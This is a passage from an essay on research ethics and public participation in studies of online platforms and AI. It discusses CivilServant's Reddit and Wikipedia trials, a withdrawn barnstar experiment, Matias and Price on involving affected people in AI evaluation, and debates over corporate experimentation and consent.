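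A null result can help a community decide how to use its volunteers' time. Greeting newcomers takes time that volunteers could spend answering questions or checking sources. If the greetings don't keep people, the community can stop, automate them or try something else. French Wikipedians seem to have chosen automation. *Enable Extension NewUserMessage on fr.wikipedia*, a request to the site's developers on Wikimedia Phabricator, cites community consensus for sending every new user an automatic welcome. The trial may or may not have influenced the request, but the two are compatible, since an automatic message takes almost no volunteer time and people may want to be polite regardless of retention.

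Some messages did work. In 2019, the lab helped Wiki Loves Africa, a project that collects photographs of the continent, test reminders to former contributors. The reminders helped bring back 70 experienced contributors, and the lab credits its experiments with more than 2,000 additional photographs that year. The reminders asked people who already knew the project to do a specific task, which is much easier than turning a stranger into a regular editor.

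### The awards study that editors stopped

Editors on English Wikipedia stopped a similar study before it started. Diyi Yang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Robert Kraut, a professor there, wanted to learn how rewards influence contributions. They planned to place thousands of barnstars, the awards editors give each other for good work, on the pages of randomly chosen people who did not know about the experiment. The university's ethics board approved the plan, but the researchers withdrew it in early 2019 after a long argument. *Random Rewards Rejected* (Kudpung, 2019), an opinion piece by one of the critics, describes the argument.

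Many editors said that random awards would make real ones less meaningful. An editor called Risker compared the plan to holding a parade for somebody who had emptied the trash. Others objected that the researchers would not ask people's permission, and one wrote that editors were "not lab rats." Because Yang had a fellowship from Facebook, some people asked who would benefit. Kraut replied that Facebook would not benefit directly, or any more than other platforms, but acknowledged that the findings could be useful to its groups. In the comments under Kudpung's article, editors added that some subjects would be minors and that everyone's reactions would be publicly visible.

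The suspicion had some history behind it. Kudpung wrote that an anonymous user whose barnstars had annoyed editors in 2011 and 2012 was a researcher, Michael Restivo, running an earlier experiment. Yang and Kraut had been more open, since they posted their proposal on a site that serves all the Wikimedia projects, but critics complained that they had not consulted English Wikipedia until objections began.

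An editor called J-Mo, who had evaluated similar research, defended the researchers, arguing that they had listened in good faith and that a kind message was unlikely to hurt anyone. He warned that attacking researchers who announce their plans would teach less scrupulous ones to keep quiet. Another editor, dlthewave, proposed that studies should need the community's approval as well as an ethics review, and that the community should be free to refuse for any reason. CivilServant was already seeking essentially this kind of community consent.

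A trial on German Wikipedia, which also handed out awards at random, gives some support to the idea that co-design might have saved the study. Its author, Jana Gallus, first telephoned respected editors and then held regular meetings with a group of them, who became founding members of the award project. Bayer (2019), in *Barnstar-like awards increase new editor retention*, reported that newcomers who received the award were 20% more likely to be active the next month, and that the effect lasted a year. The newcomers did not know about the experiment, so keeping a trial secret from its subjects does not always provoke a revolt when trusted editors know about it.

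But the studies differed in many other ways. Gallus created a new award for beginners, so she did not devalue an honor that people had spent years earning. CAT Lab's volunteers read each edit and sent private thanks only if they thought the edit deserved it. Neither Gallus nor CAT Lab had to defend a Facebook fellowship on English Wikipedia. When Bayer contrasted CAT Lab's trials with the "quite similar" Carnegie Mellon project, Just N. called the comparison absurd and sided with WereSpielChequers, who had also opposed the barnstar plan. Bayer replied that he had compared the studies without equating them.

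The withdrawn study shows that ethics board approval won't satisfy editors who think a study will damage something they value, but one such case isn't enough to establish that co-design prevents conflict. Talking to the editors sooner might have produced a different award or a different way of choosing who got it. It would not have removed the Facebook fellowship, and some editors would probably still have refused, but earlier, before the researchers had planned the whole experiment.

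## Should the public set the research questions?

Matias's argument for public involvement has three premises, which he has developed in different works. The first is that people affected by a technology know things that researchers miss, so studies that involve them are more accurate. The second is that companies control much of the data and most of the experiments, so questions that matter to the public are answered too late or not at all. The third is that people subject to an experiment should have a say in it. A scientist could accept one premise and reject another, for instance by believing that participants deserve a say but that involving them makes the science worse.

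### What affected people know

Many scientists and AI developers hold roughly that view, according to Megan Price, director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to investigate abuses. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, she recalls comparing notes with Matias at a 2023 meeting in New Mexico, after which they spent two years writing a reply. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) advise researchers who evaluate AI systems to work with "lived-experience experts," people who know a system from being affected by it. These experts can help design an evaluation, collect its data and interpret its findings.

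Evaluators studying whether a hospital's AI system improves patients' health might treat lower spending as a sign of better health, because costs are easy to track. But spending also falls when sick people stop going to the doctor, or when nobody orders the screening tests they need. Patients and nurses may well notice this before an analyst does. The example comes from HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability*, a summary of Matias and Price's paper that also explains a less obvious benefit of involving people early. When people who disagree about a system commit to a shared way of testing it, they can accept a result they dislike. Matias and Price call this equipoise, medical researchers' term for real uncertainty about which of two treatments is better.

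Their example from Chicago shows what volunteers can add to data collection. The city's police department had published summaries of complaints against officers but not the complaints themselves. After a judge ordered their release in 2020, the Invisible Institute, a local journalism nonprofit, received many unsorted documents. It organized hundreds of volunteers into reading groups, which sorted some of the complaints by hand. Tarak Shah of HRDAG and trina reynolds-tyler of the Invisible Institute then trained a machine learning model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest. The police had labeled some incidents as improper searches that the volunteers recognized as sexual assault, and a model trained on the police's labels would have repeated that understatement no matter how much data it had.

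Matias and Price also discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families reported to its child welfare service. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union found that the tool unfairly classed certain families as high risk. A tool that learns from past records can repeat their biases, and families who have dealt with the service may know which records are misleading. But the finding came from a statistical analysis, so the public's contribution is harder to tell than in Chicago, where the volunteers' own labels exposed the problem.

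People who use a system every day can still be wrong about it, as the r/worldnews moderators seem to have been when they feared that fact-checking would promote unreliable stories. Their mistake did little damage because Matias tested the worry in a trial that could provide evidence against it.

Unrepresentative participants are a more serious problem, because a trial can correct a wrong answer but can't raise a question that nobody involved thought to ask. The r/science trial measured success by what moderators removed, which suited the moderators, but a target of abuse might have asked for a separate count of insults.

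In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann questioned whether ordinary citizens could judge complicated public affairs. The philosopher John Dewey answered him, and *Experimental Publics*, a paper from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, applies their debate to public tests of generative AI. Matias opens his list of publications with a line from Dewey's *The Public and Its Problems*. In that book, Dewey compared citizens to people who can tell where a shoe hurts even if they need a shoemaker to fix it. His comparison is a good reason to give affected people a large role in choosing the problem and a smaller one in the statistics, which is roughly how CivilServant divided the work.

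Price ended her newsletter by saying that the data clearly show that public participation improves the science of AI. That claim is too strong. She and Matias had hoped from the start to show that involvement strengthens research, and they drew on projects they had worked on themselves. The Chicago project comes closest to a fair comparison, since anyone can compare the volunteers' categories with the police's. But paid lawyers reading the same complaints might have found the same thing, so the case is better evidence for the value of independent readers than for the value of lived experience.

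*Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of participatory work on cancer care, is also less encouraging. Most of the studies judged participation by whether people found a tool usable or acceptable. Few measured fairness or accountability, and the reviewers found limited evidence that participation had shaped decisions about safety. They also criticized the lack of public involvement in choosing training data and validating models, the stages where the Chicago volunteers made a difference. The review is therefore more a criticism of how projects usually involve people than evidence that involvement can't help.

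Local knowledge may also be of little use elsewhere. Matias (2026) took up this problem in December, after a visit to Brown University, in *Khipus, Creativity, and Responsible Computing at Brown*. He wrote about khipus, the knotted cords that Andean peoples used to keep records. They lasted for millennia, but nobody proposes that everyone should use them. He argued that technologies and safety schemes designed to apply everywhere lose local context, and that even when they can adapt to many places, "the color somehow drains out of them." He drew on a 2024 paper about the tension between participation and scale, co-written by one of his hosts, Harini Suresh.

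Matias did not claim to have resolved this tension. CivilServant was meant to address it by repeating each trial in many communities, but the lab does not seem to have published the necessary repeats of its early Reddit experiments.

Matias's essay also suggests why some communities may never get a trial. A doctoral student at Brown told him that she had chosen her research questions and partners partly because the people involved were organized, welcoming and enthusiastic. That is sensible for one student with limited time, but if a whole field did the same, researchers would mostly answer the questions of communities that have the time and energy to organize, and neglect people who are too busy or scattered to do so.

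### Questions that companies leave unanswered

Orben and Matias (2025) begin *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* with the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. The inquest attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content," yet scientists were still debating whether digital technologies harm people at all. Her father had spent years trying to get data from technology companies about her final months.

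Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Matias think that such delays reinforce themselves. As the University of Cambridge summarizes their argument, companies spend too little on safety research, which leaves the work to outside scientists with less money and poor access to data. These scientists can't produce strong causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments find it hard to regulate, so companies have little reason to pay for better research. Meanwhile the products keep changing, and a study may be out of date before it comes out.

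One of their remedies is a public registry where people could report harms they had experienced, much as existing programs collect reports of car crashes. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes another of their proposals, a ranked list of unconfirmed harms. Each would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Scientists could use the list to decide what to study and to justify funding requests, but they could still choose to study lower-ranked harms.

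A registry can't show how common a harm is. Suppose 500 people report that a chatbot told them to stop taking their medicine. That would be a rare failure if a million people had asked it about medicine but a disaster if only 2,000 had, and the company may be the only one that knows how many asked. People also won't report harms they don't notice, such as a website charging them more than other customers.

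Orben and Matias also want researchers to test remedies sooner. Researchers now often have to show that a product causes harm before they can test ways to make it safer. Under "minimum viable evidence," they could begin with less proof, and with less still if a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety tests. The proposal is fairly modest because it lowers the standard for testing a remedy, not for banning a product. Panels of affected people or the general public could set the standard, but so could "science courts" of experts, which would give the public little new influence.

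Matias has since tried to measure how far research depends on companies. *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science* (Matias, Waldrip and Lazer, 2026) examined the computational social science articles about technology platforms in three general scientific journals. It found that other researchers could replicate only 26% of them today. In 34%, the original team had relied on a special arrangement with a company that nobody can repeat without permission. Studies were much easier to replicate if they used an API, copied data from web pages or took place on a nonprofit platform.

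These figures show how hard it is to check published answers, not whether the answers were right. They also leave out the questions that companies kept anyone from studying, because those questions produced no articles. Leading journals may also publish a disproportionate number of large studies that use company data. The paper is good evidence that companies limit what outsiders can verify, but weaker evidence that they keep important questions from being asked.

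Public involvement won't necessarily produce answers faster either. Matias published the r/worldnews results about six years after the trial, which is very late on the timescale that worries him and Orben.

Companies' own experiments can protect people too. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended them after an outcry over a study in which Facebook changed how much emotional content more than half a million users saw. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) described what she called the "A/B illusion," in which people think it is worse to randomly assign users to one of two options than to impose one of them, untested, on everybody.

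Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, gave the example of a chief executive who wants her employees to save more for retirement. She suspects that telling them what colleagues their age are saving would help. She could put this information in everyone's letter or in nobody's. If she puts it in half the letters, chosen at random, she will find out whether it works, but people may then accuse her of experimenting on her staff without consent.

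Meyer defends only low-risk tests of a company's own practices, where the people tested stand to benefit and asking them first would spoil the result. Her defense excludes experiments designed to get more money from customers. She also supports outside review and telling people afterwards, and thinks that a company that ignores an important result may have a duty to disclose it.

Psychologists disagree about how common the illusion is. They have studied "experiment aversion," the tendency to rate an experiment less favorably than the policies it compares. Mazar and colleagues repeated an earlier study and tried six variations, concluding that the aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied, in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, that the direct repetition had succeeded and that the variations had changed the scenarios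 in several ways. Meyer's ethical point doesn't depend on who is right, because a test can be better than a guess even if most people already think so.

Meyer's argument is also compatible with Matias's, because she compares testing with not testing, whereas he asks who chooses the tests and who sees the results. A company could follow all her rules and still never test whether its main product makes people lonely, because it would prefer not to know. Meyer herself wrote that a company like Facebook would be shirking its responsibility if it had inconclusive evidence of harm and did not try to learn the truth.

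Communities that run their own trials still depend on the companies that own the platforms. The r/worldnews moderators could not have tested a different ranking formula, and Reddit could have ended their trial by closing its API. Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the two describe transparency as a "coevolutionary race" in which some groups advance science while others try to prevent it. If they are right, communities would be unwise to rely on a single source of data. Wikipedia is a safer partner because a nonprofit runs it, but studying Wikipedia won't answer most of the public's questions about commercial platforms.

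### Who can consent for a community

In his thesis, Matias called for democratic experiments, and he tried to run them through CivilServant by seeking community consent. But nobody elects Reddit's moderators, and their agreement doesn't mean that every member agrees, as the 2015 strike had shown. Consent was especially indirect in the r/science trial, which mainly studied newcomers. They had little chance to influence the moderators who agreed on their behalf.

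Meyer's reasoning is a good defense of the moderators. They could already have posted the rules in every discussion, or in none, without asking anyone, so posting them in randomly chosen discussions exposed newcomers to nothing the moderators couldn't have imposed anyway. The trial also collected data, and some members might object to that alone. Still, the moderators' consent and an ethics board's review seem enough for a low-risk change within moderators' ordinary powers. They would not be enough for an experiment that deceived members about who was talking to them or gathered private information, because moderators have no authority to do those things themselves.

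A forum could make its consent more representative with little effort. Meyer explains that American ethics boards must include at least one non-scientist and at least one person from outside the institution, though a single member often fills both roles. Moderators could similarly invite a few ordinary members, including some recent arrivals, to review a proposed trial with them.

Matias has also worked on giving individuals a say after a study. He and Jonathan Zong, a computer scientist at MIT, tested Bartleby, a system that Zong created and named after a Herman Melville character who politely declines requests. It sends each participant a link to a website where, according to MIT's *3 Questions*, they can read about the study, see what data the researchers collected about them and give feedback. They can also opt out and have the researchers asked to delete their data. In 2020, Zong and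 Matias used it with 4,766 people on Twitter and 1,342 on Reddit, which shows that researchers can debrief thousands of participants individually.

Opting out afterwards removes a person's data but can't undo the experience of, for example, seeing a message asking them to fact-check a story. Deletions could also distort the findings if the people who disliked an intervention most were the most likely to withdraw. Debriefing doesn't necessarily satisfy people either. Desposato found in 2018 that adding it to studies without consent did not significantly change how acceptable people found them. Some participants used Bartleby to discuss their voice and power in research, but the study was already over, so their comments could influence only later studies.

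### Choosing, advising and vetoing

Having a say in research can mean choosing the question, advising on how to study it or vetoing the study. People who start as advisers sometimes influence the choice of questions too. The volunteers who sorted Chicago's police complaints noticed many complaints that officers had failed to respond to missing persons reports. This prompted reynolds-tyler and Sarah Conway to investigate these failures, and their work won a Pulitzer Prize.

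Matias defends all these powers, but not for everyone in every study. With Price, he mainly argues that affected people should advise on design, data and interpretation. With Orben, he proposes that public reports should influence which harms scientists study first. He went further in CivilServant's trials, where communities could bring questions about their own policies and refuse or stop a study. He does not argue that the public should set every research question, and CAT Lab begins some studies before any community has asked for them.

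The Reddit trials came closest to giving communities all three powers. Moderators on r/science and r/worldnews brought the problems, helped plan the tests and could have called them off. French Wikipedians also had their own question, about welcome messages. In the thanks trial, the subject came largely from the researchers, and editors mostly advised and consented. None of these communities seems to have used its veto. English Wikipedia's editors had no formal veto, but they got Carnegie Mellon's researchers to withdraw their awards study.

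A veto is easiest to justify when the people who hold it bear the risks of the study. It makes much less sense for a company under investigation. Matias has published an audit of Google's and Facebook's political advertising policies, a kind of research that would hardly exist if companies could forbid it. Moderators are a harder case, because they share a trial's risks but also have power over their members. Someone who suspects moderators of deleting comments unfairly needs a study that they can't veto.
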